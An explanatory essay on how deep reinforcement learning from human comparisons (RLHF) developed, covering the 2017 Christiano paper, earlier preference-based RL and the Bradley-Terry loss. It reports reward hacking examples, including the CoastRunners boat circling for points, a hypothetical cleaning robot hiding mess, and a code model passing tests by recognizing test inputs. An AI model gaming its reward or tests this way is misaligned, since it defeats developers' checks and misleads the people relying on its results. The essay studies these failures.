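# What AI safety motivation changed in the design of deep reward learning from human comparisons

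## How an agent learns a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human comparisons trains a computer program toward a goal that nobody has written down as code. A person looks at two examples of what the program does and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, a second program can predict them, and its predictions become the score that the first program tries to raise. The method is now mostly known by a later name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of several stages in training current language models.

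Later work usually cites the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Part of their reason was safety, because a system may satisfy a badly written objective without doing what the people who wrote it wanted. Roboticists had already trained agents from comparisons, mostly for other reasons, and statisticians had turned comparisons into scores since at least the 1950s. This raises the question of how much the safety motive changed the method, and how much it changed only the way people talked about it.

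### Reinforcement learning with one robot

Hopper is a simulated robot that is little more than a single jointed leg. Many times a second, its control program receives an observation (the angles of the joints, how fast the body is moving) and chooses an action (how hard to turn each joint). The rule that picks the action is called the policy. In the 2017 work, the policy is a neural network that starts with random settings, so at first the leg flails and falls.

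Reinforcement learning (RL) improves the policy by trial and error. After every step a reward function returns a number that depends on what the agent saw and did. In the usual Hopper task a person has written this function as code, and it pays mainly for moving forward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. What it tries to maximize is the discounted sum

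r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues used γ = 0.995 for their robots, which means that a reward 200 steps away counts for a bit more than a third of an immediate one.

A trajectory is a full record of the agent's observations and actions, and a clip is a short segment of a trajectory. For the simulated robots, a clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot.

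Suppose the leg should do a backflip. If the code rewards rotation, the leg may score well by rolling along the floor, and if it rewards height, the leg may simply jump. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on the stated reward without doing the intended task. Anyone can recognize a backflip, so a person could watch the agent and give the reward directly, but that would take too long. An Atari agent in the 2017 experiments trained for 50 million steps, at 15 steps per second of play, which comes to more than 900 hours, and a typical experiment needs several runs. The 5,500 comparisons that people made for each game involved only about five hours of footage.

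### The loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues used a reward model, a function that learns from a small number of human judgments and then scores everything else the agent does. Three processes keep the reward model and the agent's policy up to date.

The policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories. A standard RL algorithm trains it, except that the rewards in the sum above come from the reward model.

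Meanwhile, a second process selects pairs of clips from those trajectories and sends them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, rates them as equally good, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.

The third process refits the reward model to all the answers so far. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a network is adjusted until its predictions agree with recorded examples, in this case human choices. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons links the choices to rewards.

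These processes run asynchronously, so none has to wait for another. The acting process sends trajectories to the asking process, answers go to the fitting process, and updated reward model parameters go back to the policy. The reward for the same behavior changes as answers come in, so Christiano and colleagues chose RL algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. In the algorithm they used for robots, they also adjusted a bonus for trying varied actions, because a policy that settles too early cannot adapt when the reward changes.

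Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Early on, the person presumably had to choose between two clips of flailing. Choosing the one closer to a flip makes the reward model favor that movement, so the policy produces more of it and the next pairs are a little closer to the goal. By the end, the leg could flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers did the teaching, so the backflip is good evidence that the loop can teach a task without a written reward, but it doesn't show whether lay people could teach one this way.

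For the other experiments, they chose tasks that do have a written reward, hid it from the agent, and used it only to measure the result. Atari games display the score on screen, so they blacked it out. Many simulated robot tasks restart when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal. They replaced these restarts with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the comparisons, like the rest of the reward.

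With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained by the same RL algorithm on the true reward. Results on Atari varied more. On Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. On Enduro, a driving game, the human-trained agent beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because the human raters gave credit for any progress toward overtaking a car, while the game gives points only for overtaking. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so the differences between games are less reliable than the general finding that the loop works.

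### Four aims

Christiano and colleagues list what they wanted from a solution. It should

1. handle tasks in which people can recognize the desired behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it,
2. let non-expert users do the teaching,
3. scale to large problems, and
4. use little of people's time.

The first aim rules out the main alternative at the time, in which an expert performed the task and the machine either copied the expert or inferred a reward from the performance (inverse reinforcement learning), because a person can't easily control a robot with dozens of joints and an inhuman body. The reward model reconciles the remaining aims, which would otherwise conflict because larger problems need more experience and therefore more supervision.

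### Where the parts came from

**Paired comparisons and learned ranking.** In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in which the difference between two items' scores determines the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Christiano and colleagues adopt this model and note that chess ratings work on much the same principle. Later machine learning methods computed an item's score from its features, which made it possible to rank items that nobody had compared. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes two such systems, neither of which involves an agent acting over time. One helps a user find a good rendering of a computer-generated image by having the user rank candidates, and the other improves its recommendations based on which item a user picks from a small set.

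**Preference-based reinforcement learning.** Akrour and colleagues applied ranking to agents that act. They had swarm robots in mind, where the goal is defined only for the group, so an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. The expert can still tell whether the latest attempt is better than the best one so far. In their procedure, the robot repeatedly demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and looks for a better policy. They tested this on two small problems, driving a car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 rankings, it performed as well as a method that learned from an expert's demonstration. The rankings came from a program (later called a synthetic oracle), not a human expert.

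In the same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used shorter material. An expert compares two short snippets that begin from the same state and prefers the one closer to what an ideal policy would have done. Wilson and colleagues argued that short pairs are easier for people to assess, but a program, not a person, again gave the answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their way of collecting judgments closely follows this work, but their clips generally begin from different states. This makes the comparison less clear, since a clip may look better only because of a lucky starting position.

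In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2012, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues used comparisons to avoid arbitrary numerical rewards, such as the −60 that one medical study assigned to the death of a patient. Chess annotators mark a move as good or as a blunder without saying by how much, and Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted learning algorithms that could use that kind of feedback. Their algorithm learns to rank the actions available in each state.

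By 2017 there was enough of this research for *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) to give a general recipe: produce trajectories, choose a pair, ask the expert, fit a function to the answers, derive a new policy from it, and repeat. Christiano and colleagues use the same loop, except that their steps do not take turns. Their formula appears in the survey's table of alternatives, next to the one Akrour had used. Wirth and colleagues also state that they know of no algorithm that can handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, but the agents of Christiano and colleagues learned from such comparisons. Akrour and Fürnkranz both co-wrote the survey, so they had some stake in presenting the field as a single family of methods.

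*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent act and signals approval or disapproval. The program fits a model to these signals and picks the action it expects the trainer to approve of most. It has no written reward, and lay people did the training. A TAMER agent does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. This works when a person follows the agent closely, but becomes impractical over hundreds of hours of play.

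Historians of the method disagree about which of these lines of work matters most. Lambert begins with TAMER as one of the first approaches that resemble the modern one, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two 2011 papers on preference-based RL, one of them by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag. Either way, three of the four aims of 2017 had appeared in earlier work. Wilson and colleagues had already argued that an expert may recognize a behavior that is hard to demonstrate. Knox and Stone wanted lay people to be able to teach agents, and used them as teachers. Akrour and colleagues built their whole method around saving the expert's time. The earlier work lacked only the fourth aim, handling large problems.

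### Candidates for novelty

If the safety motive did add something, there are three likely candidates. The first is learning a reward for tasks with no programmatic objective, such as the backflip. The second is querying non-expert raters asynchronously and at scale. Kaufmann and colleagues treat asynchrony as a defining feature of the method, so that the agent never has to wait for a person and the person need not always be present. The third is explicit attention to overoptimization, which is training so hard against a reward model that the model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

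Each part of the method can then receive one of four verdicts.

- *Inherited*: earlier work had the part, and it did the same job there.
- *Enlarged*: earlier work had the part, and the later version differs in size, speed or cost.
- *Reframed*: the part is the same and only the reason given for it has changed. If one struck every mention of safety from the later paper, the design would read like the older one.
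- *New*: no earlier work had the part in a form that did the same job.

It is hard to tell which parts of the design were enlarged and which were new, because growth can force a change of design. Akrour and colleagues could model the expert with a simple weighted sum. Learning video games without hand-made features needed neural networks, and Christiano and colleagues explain their asynchronous training and their use of several reward models at once as ways of coping with the move to neural networks.

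In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) modestly describe their "key contribution" over earlier work as being "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning". They add that their agents learned much more complex behavior than earlier ones. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), including Peter Stone, who worked on TAMER, similarly describe the work in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* as an extension of older preference-based methods to deep RL. Such statements are useful evidence, especially when authors claim less than they might have, but authors write them for reviewers, with particular rivals in mind, and cannot know which details will matter ten years later. Comparing the old and new algorithms step by step provides separate evidence, as do experiments that remove one part and measure the effect.

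## Why researchers wanted to replace the written reward

A good backflip is easy to recognize but hard to describe in code, so it shows why researchers might want to learn a reward instead of writing one. Years before 2017, roboticists and researchers working on medical treatment wanted to teach tasks that had no written reward, so this aim was not unique to safety researchers. The groups differed mainly in why they wanted it.

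### Tasks without a number

Akrour and colleagues presented their 2012 work as a way to do RL with little prior knowledge. RL projects usually start with expert knowledge, such as a good reward function, a useful description of the robot's situation, a demonstration, or a simulator accurate enough to practice in. The researchers expected to have none of these for swarm robots. They replaced the reward with rankings and the hand-made description with a clustering program that sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into groups. They could then describe a whole behavior by the fraction of time spent in each group.

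Fürnkranz and colleagues instead objected that some tasks have no natural numerical reward. An elevator can be scored by how long people wait, and a walking robot by how far it walks. In soccer, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but any figure for the difference is a guess, as was the −60 for a patient's death.

Ordinary RL can rank any two trajectories because it reduces each one to a sum of rewards. Fürnkranz and colleagues did without numerical rewards and assumed only a partial order, in which some pairs of trajectories are incomparable. For example, one cancer treatment may shrink a tumor faster than another but do the patient more harm, and a doctor need not rank the two. Christiano and colleagues later stayed closer to the written reward on this point. Their raters can call two clips incomparable, but the reward model still gives each clip a number.

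Another robotics group made the complaint closest to the safety argument. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) wrote that defining rewards by hand "often leads to undesired emergent behavior", citing a 1999 paper on reward design by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Russell later warned publicly about advanced AI, and the 2017 paper cites him for that. Daniel and colleagues also thought that writing a reward by hand saves less work than it seems to, because the expert has to design the reward function instead of the robot's controller.

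Daniel and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with a five-fingered hand, which had to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. The robot had no camera, and the reward could depend only on the forces at its fingertips. With a hand-written reward based on total force across the fingers, the robot learned to lift the box reliably in two trials and in 10 of 15 grasps at the end of a third, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. When the robot instead learned a reward from an expert's ratings of some of the grasps, it ended all three trials with stable grasps that kept the orientation. They call their hand-written reward naive, and a more careful one might have done better, but the experiment shows that a quick reward can miss something an expert notices at once. The expert gave numerical ratings rather than comparisons, but was still teaching a real robot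 a task for which nobody had a satisfactory written reward, three years before the backflip.

The 2017 work took its aim from earlier research, but it reduced how much of the objective people have to write. Daniel and colleagues assumed that someone had already chosen the features that matter, such as fingertip force, and that choice is itself part of specifying the objective. The 2017 Atari reward models received only images of the screen and had to learn which features mattered.

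### A slightly wrong reward and a strong optimizer

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave another reason to distrust the written reward. It lists reward hacking as one of five problems related to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which can close its eyes if it earns reward for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it earns reward for each one it cleans up. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 paper.

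Amodei and colleagues trace such cases to general causes. An agent usually sees only part of what its designer cares about, so the reward has to rely on imperfect perception. A more complicated agent has more strategies available, so it is more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the reward. A quantity that normally tracks success may also stop tracking it once an agent optimizes for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot that uses more bleach has ordinarily done more cleaning, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

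A better optimizer is more likely to exploit a flaw in a written reward. If the reward scores 999 of every 1,000 behaviors correctly and the last one far too high, an agent that tries ten behaviors at random has about a 1% chance of finding the flaw. With the same reward, an agent that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find it, and because it keeps whichever behavior scores highest, it will settle on the overscored one.

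In 2016, Amodei and colleagues accepted that designers could often correct a bad reward in the simple systems of the day once someone noticed it. They expected this to work less well as rewards became more complicated and agents acted over longer periods, and they argued that the causes of bad rewards were general enough to deserve research of their own. This was a forecast based on real but mostly harmless examples, such as an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer.

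The best-known example came at the end of that year, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers had included CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, in an internal benchmark. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

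DeepMind (2020) later explained the same case as a mistake in reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 how to do this safely. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and pays

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. For a boat, Φ could be the distance covered along the course. With γ close to 1, a boat that circles back to where it started has gained almost nothing, because it loses on the way back what it earned on the way out. The targets in CoastRunners pay again on every lap.

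RL researchers therefore already knew this kind of failure. The safety researchers concluded more broadly that people often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use proxies that are easy to measure, and in some systems the result could be dangerous. In its post, OpenAI suggested three remedies, including human feedback. It speculated that a very small amount of feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles, though nobody had tested this on the boat.

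In 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defined the idea mathematically. A proxy is unhackable if no policy change that raises it also lowers the true reward. Useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Even so, the results reveal a conflict between using a reward function to describe a narrow task and using it to keep an AI system in line with what people value.

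### Approval in place of goals

Christiano had earlier proposed a more radical remedy than learning the reward. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur's only goal is to take whichever action he estimates Hugh would rate most highly after thinking about it at length.

Christiano thought the main advantage was that mistakes would do less damage. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work and Hugh soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from its users. The drawback is that an action has to look good to both Hugh and Arthur, so the weaker judge of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

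The 2017 algorithm, which Christiano helped build, differs from the design his essay had favored on safety grounds. It maximizes a discounted sum of predicted rewards, so the agent can accept a bad-looking step now for more reward later, and can steer toward whatever the reward model overrates. Christiano had noted a similar risk in the essay, that an agent that maximizes approval may find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. TAMER, from 2009, is closer to Arthur because its agent does not add up future rewards either, but Knox and Stone had no safety argument for this. They relied on the trainer to judge long-term effects. Someone who sees a clip of a second or two can't do that, which is probably why Christiano and colleagues went back to summing rewards.

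The design owes more to Christiano's concern about how much supervision people can provide. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, he argued that researchers must learn to measure how well machines do what people want, even once the machines surpass human intelligence. Amodei and colleagues discuss human feedback mainly as a way to achieve what they call scalable oversight, and less as a cure for reward hacking. They consider cases where the designer knows the right objective, or can ask a person about it, but evaluating it at every step would be impractical. They propose that an agent should see its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes and learn to predict the rest. They cite Daniel and colleagues' robotics work as an example that uses direct human feedback.

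Amodei and colleagues also suggested that researchers begin with simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes, then try Atari games, and then tasks such as robot locomotion, if possible with rewards from a person. The 2017 experiments cover a pendulum, seven Atari games and several simulated robots that walk, run or swim. This overlap is fairly good evidence that the safety agenda influenced the choice of experiments, though anyone in deep RL might have picked these standard test problems. Amodei and colleagues remark that progress in this area would probably help RL in general, regardless of its effect on safety.

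### Two introductions to the same work

*Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's blog post announcing the 2017 paper, gives the safety reason more prominence than the paper does. It begins with the claim that one step toward safe AI is to remove the need for people to write goal functions, because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior. It ends by inviting readers to join OpenAI's safety team.

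The paper's abstract doesn't mention safety, and its introduction opens with a practical problem that a roboticist might also have started from. RL has succeeded on tasks with a clear reward, but many tasks lack one. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple reward function would often produce behavior that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Two sentences then connect this difficulty to recent concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of RL systems, and describe communicating our real objectives as a significant step toward addressing those concerns. The introduction would still give a complete reason for the work without those two sentences.

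The safety reason may have mattered more to the scale of the project. If a slightly wrong reward becomes more dangerous as the optimizer improves, a method that works only on small problems doesn't help much, so it makes sense to test reward learning on the strongest RL algorithms available. Christiano and colleagues end with this idea, hoping that powerful RL systems can serve complex human values instead of simple goals. But they also place their work within a general trend of moving reward learning to large neural networks, citing similar steps in inverse RL and imitation learning, and that trend could have produced much the same paper without the safety motive.

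### Three behaviors without a score

Most of the 2017 experiments use tasks with a written reward that the researchers hid from the agent. The backflip is one of only three with goals that the environment's own reward doesn't describe. In the second, a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons in under an hour. In the third, an agent playing Enduro learned to keep level with other moving cars instead of overtaking them, from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly even with them for a substantial part of the game, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers used the same settings as in the other experiments, so they did not have to tune the algorithm for each new behavior.

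Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for all three behaviors themselves, knowing how the algorithm worked. Their written instructions for contractors include an "even mode" for Enduro, which asks raters to prefer clips in which the car neither passes other cars nor falls behind them, but they report only their own feedback for this behavior. They had no written reward to measure against and report no scores, so the evidence is their descriptions and videos.

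The paper describes it as unclear how anyone could write a reward by hand that would produce these behaviors. Yet the blog post contains one for the backflip, which took OpenAI two hours to write. In words, it is

reward = spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × slide)

where spin is how fast the body rotates backward, height is how far it is off the ground, effort adds up each joint's torque times its speed, and slide is how fast the body moves backward. Because spin multiplies everything else, the leg earns nothing unless it rotates.

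The leg might be able to exploit the formula by rolling along the floor. If we ignore effort and slide, a spin of 5 gives a reward of 5 × 1.3 = 6.5 at a height of 1 and 5 × 1.06 = 5.3 at a height of 0.2, so rotating near the floor gives about four fifths as much reward as rotating in the air. The leg learned to flip anyway, perhaps because it can spin faster in the air. It's hard to predict which behavior a reward will produce, even with the code, and this is a decent argument for watching and judging the behavior instead.

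OpenAI's post calls the backflip trained with a hand-written reward a lot less elegant than the one trained from comparisons. That is one attempt at one task, judged by the people who built the competing method. Still, the post puts the point better than the paper does by describing the backflip as simple to judge but challenging to specify. The other two behaviors, keeping level with other cars in Enduro and running on one leg, are probably also challenging but possible to specify. Enduro already counts the cars a player has passed, so a programmer could penalize any change in the count. A reward for running on one leg could favor speed and penalize every touch of the other foot. The 2017 experiments include no tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which would have been a much stronger test of the claim.

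### Hiding the real reward

In tasks that had a written reward, Christiano and colleagues tried to keep it from leaking to the agent. They covered the score on Atari screens, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

A less obvious leak comes from episodes that end early. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and gives a reward of 1 at every step. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a robot that falls after 20 steps receives a discounted total of about 19 (at γ = 0.995), while one that stays up for 1,000 steps receives about 199. The agent will learn to stand, and anyone who sees the result will wrongly credit the human comparisons. The researchers therefore made every robot episode the same length. In Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that play became one continuous episode.

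Christiano and colleagues seem to have changed the standard tasks for experimental reasons rather than for safety. They say they changed how episodes end to remove a subtle source of supervision, which could confound an attempt to learn only from human preferences. Any careful experimenter who wanted to claim that an agent learned only from those preferences would need the same controls. The researchers also dropped the standard robot tasks' penalty on large torques, because a person watching a video can't see torque and so can't express a preference about it.

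The 2017 experiments removed the score from the screen because they were designed to test whether an agent could learn from comparisons alone. A researcher mainly interested in reward hacking might have left it there. Amodei and colleagues had expected an agent learning Atari games from a few direct reward signals to rely almost entirely on the displayed score, and they proposed a variant in which the agent could alter the display without altering the real score. That variant would have tested directly whether an agent games its reward.

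### The vocabulary spreads

By the end of 2017, AI safety vocabulary had entered the older field of preference-based RL. Wirth and colleagues submitted their survey of that field in December 2016 and revised it in November 2017. It lists four problems that make rewards hard to design. The first is reward hacking, for which the survey cites Amodei and colleagues and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera can't see it. The others are the difficulty of shaping, the need for infinite penalties when some event must never happen, and trade-offs between several goals. The survey's example of an infinite penalty is the death of a patient, which Fürnkranz and colleagues had used in 2012 to show that reward numbers can be arbitrary.

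The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists reward hacking first among the problems with written rewards, but doesn't mention avoiding it as a benefit of preferences. The benefits it gives are freedom from arbitrary rewards, reward shaping, reward engineering and fixed trade-offs. Most of the algorithms in the survey were older than the term "reward hacking", and adopting the term didn't change them. The survey also mentions that algorithms could give more weight to comparisons that involve high-risk behavior, an idea that a concern with accidents might have suggested. Every method Wirth and colleagues knew of weighted all comparisons equally, as did Christiano and colleagues.

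A year later, safety research borrowed from preference-based RL in turn. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) starts from much the same observation as preference-based RL had, that many real-world problems lack a suitable reward function, partly because users understand their own objectives only implicitly. The paper says this difficulty gives rise to the "agent alignment problem" of how to create agents that behave as their users intend.

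### Checkable and learned rewards

In 2025 and 2026, developers of language models still train them with written rewards as well as learned ones. Code can compare the answer to a math problem with a known solution, or run a program against a set of tests, and the result serves as the reward. No such check exists for a tactful letter or a useful summary, so a reward model fitted to people's judgments (or to another model's) provides the score. Fürnkranz and colleagues made a similar distinction between tasks that naturally produce a number and tasks that don't. A check can still be slightly wrong, as when a model asked to write a working program passes the tests with code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

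## The statistical model that turns choices into rewards

A rater's comparison of two clips contains no number, but the RL algorithm needs a reward for every step. To get rewards from comparisons, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that predicts how likely a person is to choose one clip over the other. Developers of language models still use it to train most of their reward models. It is much older than AI safety research, so if safety concerns changed this part of the method, the change must be in the details around the formula.

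### From two clips to a probability

Say the reward model has scored every step in two clips of the Hopper leg. The program adds up the scores within each clip, which gives the totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

With totals of 2 and 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so P = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because P depends only on the difference between the totals.

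Next, the program computes a loss that measures how badly the prediction fits the rater's answer. The loss is −log P (with natural logarithms) if the rater chose the first clip and −log(1 − P) if the rater chose the second. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater agrees with the reward model and 1.31 if not. When a rater marks the clips as equally good, the loss is the average of the two formulas, which is smallest when the totals are equal. Training lowers the sum of the losses over all recorded comparisons. This sum is called the cross-entropy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

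The less likely the reward model considered an answer, the more that answer changes the totals. In the example, training pushes R₂ up and R₁ down with a strength of 0.73 if the rater picks the second clip, but pushes them the other way with a strength of only 0.27 if the rater picks the first. Every step in a clip gets the same push because the total is a sum. One comparison therefore can't show whether the leg did well because of its takeoff or its landing, and the network has to learn this from many clips.

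The sum also weights every step of a clip equally, as if the rater didn't care when something good happens, although the policy discounts later rewards. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have added a discount or tried to infer the rater's own. Adding the policy's discount would have made little difference, because at γ = 0.995 the last step of a 60-step clip still counts about three quarters as much as the first. Wirth and colleagues report in their survey that earlier methods left out the discount too.

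Comparisons can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 5 to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices, because both clips have the same number of steps and their totals rise equally. Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them. The choice of zero does no harm because no episode ends early.

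### Where the formula came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone suggested that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. If these impressions follow a bell curve around a typical value, and people choose whichever of two objects impresses them more at that moment, the chance of choosing one over the other depends on the gap between their typical values.

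Bradley and Terry's 1952 model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability of choosing item i over item j to pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as exp(r), as Lambert does, gives the formula for clips. With their scales matched, Thurstone's curve and Bradley and Terry's never differ by more than about one percentage point, but the small probabilities they give to a mistake on a very lopsided pair differ by a large factor.

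The psychologists Roger Shepard (1957) and Duncan Luce (1959) developed related rules. Luce's rule covers a choice among any number of options and gives each a probability proportional to its strength. Christiano and colleagues describe their formula as a special case of it. On the usual chess rating scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 rating points.

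These models score only the items on a given list. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, computed scores from features instead, for web search, with a small neural network called RankNet. Their loss is the same as the one from 2017. Let o be the difference between two scores, and let t be 1 if the first item should rank higher, 0 if the second should, and ½ for a tie. They start from the cross-entropy

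−t log P − (1 − t) log(1 − P), with P = exp(o) / (1 + exp(o))

Since log P = o − log(1 + exp(o)) and log(1 − P) = −log(1 + exp(o)), this simplifies to

−t·o + log(1 + exp(o))

Setting o = R₁ − R₂ gives the loss for one pair of clips. If the clips' total rewards are 2 and 1 and the rater chose the first, the loss is −1 + 1.31 = 0.31, as before. RankNet handles ties in the same way, though Burges and colleagues found that training on ties made little difference on artificial data.

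Christiano and colleagues don't cite RankNet, and they may have gone straight to the older statistics. Burges and colleagues knew of Bradley and Terry's model but thought it too restrictive, because no set of strengths can make A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. (B would need a strength of zero to be sure of losing to A, and then it couldn't beat C.)

RankNet's roughly 3.5 million pairs came from 384,314 search results, and researchers built them from human judges' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 rather than from direct comparisons. The network's input for each result was a list of 569 features, many of them simple counts. With a hidden layer of ten units, it scored 0.488 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, against 0.477 without a hidden layer, a difference within the margin of error.

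Ranking support vector machines do without probabilities. Akrour and colleagues used one in APRIL. If d is how much higher the preferred trajectory scores, the loss is

max(0, 1 − d)

Akrour and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is zero for a pair once it is in the right order with a gap of at least 1. Their method also penalizes large weights, since otherwise it could widen every gap by scaling up all the weights. The logistic loss in RankNet and the 2017 work never reaches zero, so a slightly wider gap always lowers it. Akrour and colleagues had so few rankings compared with the number of features that they could assume some set of weights agreed with every answer. They therefore had less need for a model of how often the expert errs.

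### When the rater makes a mistake

Under the basic formula, a single mistaken answer can badly distort the reward model. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 higher than the other and the rater picks the lower-scoring clip by mistake. The formula gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005, so its loss is about 10, roughly the combined loss of 32 answers that agree with the model when the scores differ by 1.

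Christiano and colleagues assume instead that raters answer at random 10% of the time. The probability becomes

0.9 × P + 0.05

because a random answer picks either clip half the time. For totals of 2 and 1 it falls only from 0.73 to 0.71, but the wrong click at a difference of 10 now has a probability of 0.05 and a loss of about 3. The table shows the loss for one comparison under each rule.

| Lead of the clip the rater chose | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Logistic loss, 10% random answers |
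|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| −10 | 11 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

Assuming that 10% of answers are random shrinks the gradient on the predicted totals even more than it shrinks the loss. When the chosen clip's predicted total is 10 lower than the other's, the gradient is more than a thousand times smaller with the assumption than without it. The answer then has almost no effect on the reward model, which helps if the rater made a mistake but slows the correction if the rater was right and the model was badly wrong.

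Earlier methods usually assumed that people make mistakes only, or mostly, on close pairs. Wilson and colleagues use Thurstone's bell curve, so the expert is unsure when two snippets are about equally far from what the ideal policy would do. The survey reports that Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) used the same curve. Thurstone's curve penalizes a wrong choice more than the logistic curve does. With the two scales matched, the mistake at a difference of 10 would add about 20 to the loss.

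Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, model the user's competence with a single number δ. Let z be the true difference in value between two demonstrations. If z is larger than δ, the user always answers correctly. Otherwise, the user answers correctly with probability (δ + z) / (2δ), which rises linearly from ½ at z = 0. With δ = 2, the user is right 75% of the time at z = 1, close to the 73% in the example above, and always right at z = 2.

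This also makes a large mistake impossible, so a single one would rule out the user's real preferences. Akrour and colleagues saw the problem in 2014 and allowed δ to vary from one answer to the next, anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging over these values gives a probability of

½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + log(M / z))

for z between 0 and M. With M = 2 and z = 1, this is 0.92. Mistakes on pairs that differ by more than M remain impossible, while the 2017 formula gives a slip at least a 5% chance however far apart the clips are.

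They also tested the effect of the program misjudging its user's competence, with simulated users in a small grid of 25 states. The final result depended mainly on the user's actual competence. But when the program underestimated the user, the user made more mistakes, because the program learned more slowly and kept showing poor demonstrations that were hard to tell apart. This suggests that the choice of error model can affect how many errors the user makes.

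Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the logistic curve a year before Christiano and colleagues. They blended it with a strict rule that gives a pair a probability of 1 if the reward model orders it correctly and 0 otherwise. With N comparisons, the strict rule has weight (N − 1)/N and the curve has weight 1/N, so ordering one more pair correctly is always worth more than widening the gaps between pairs that are already right.

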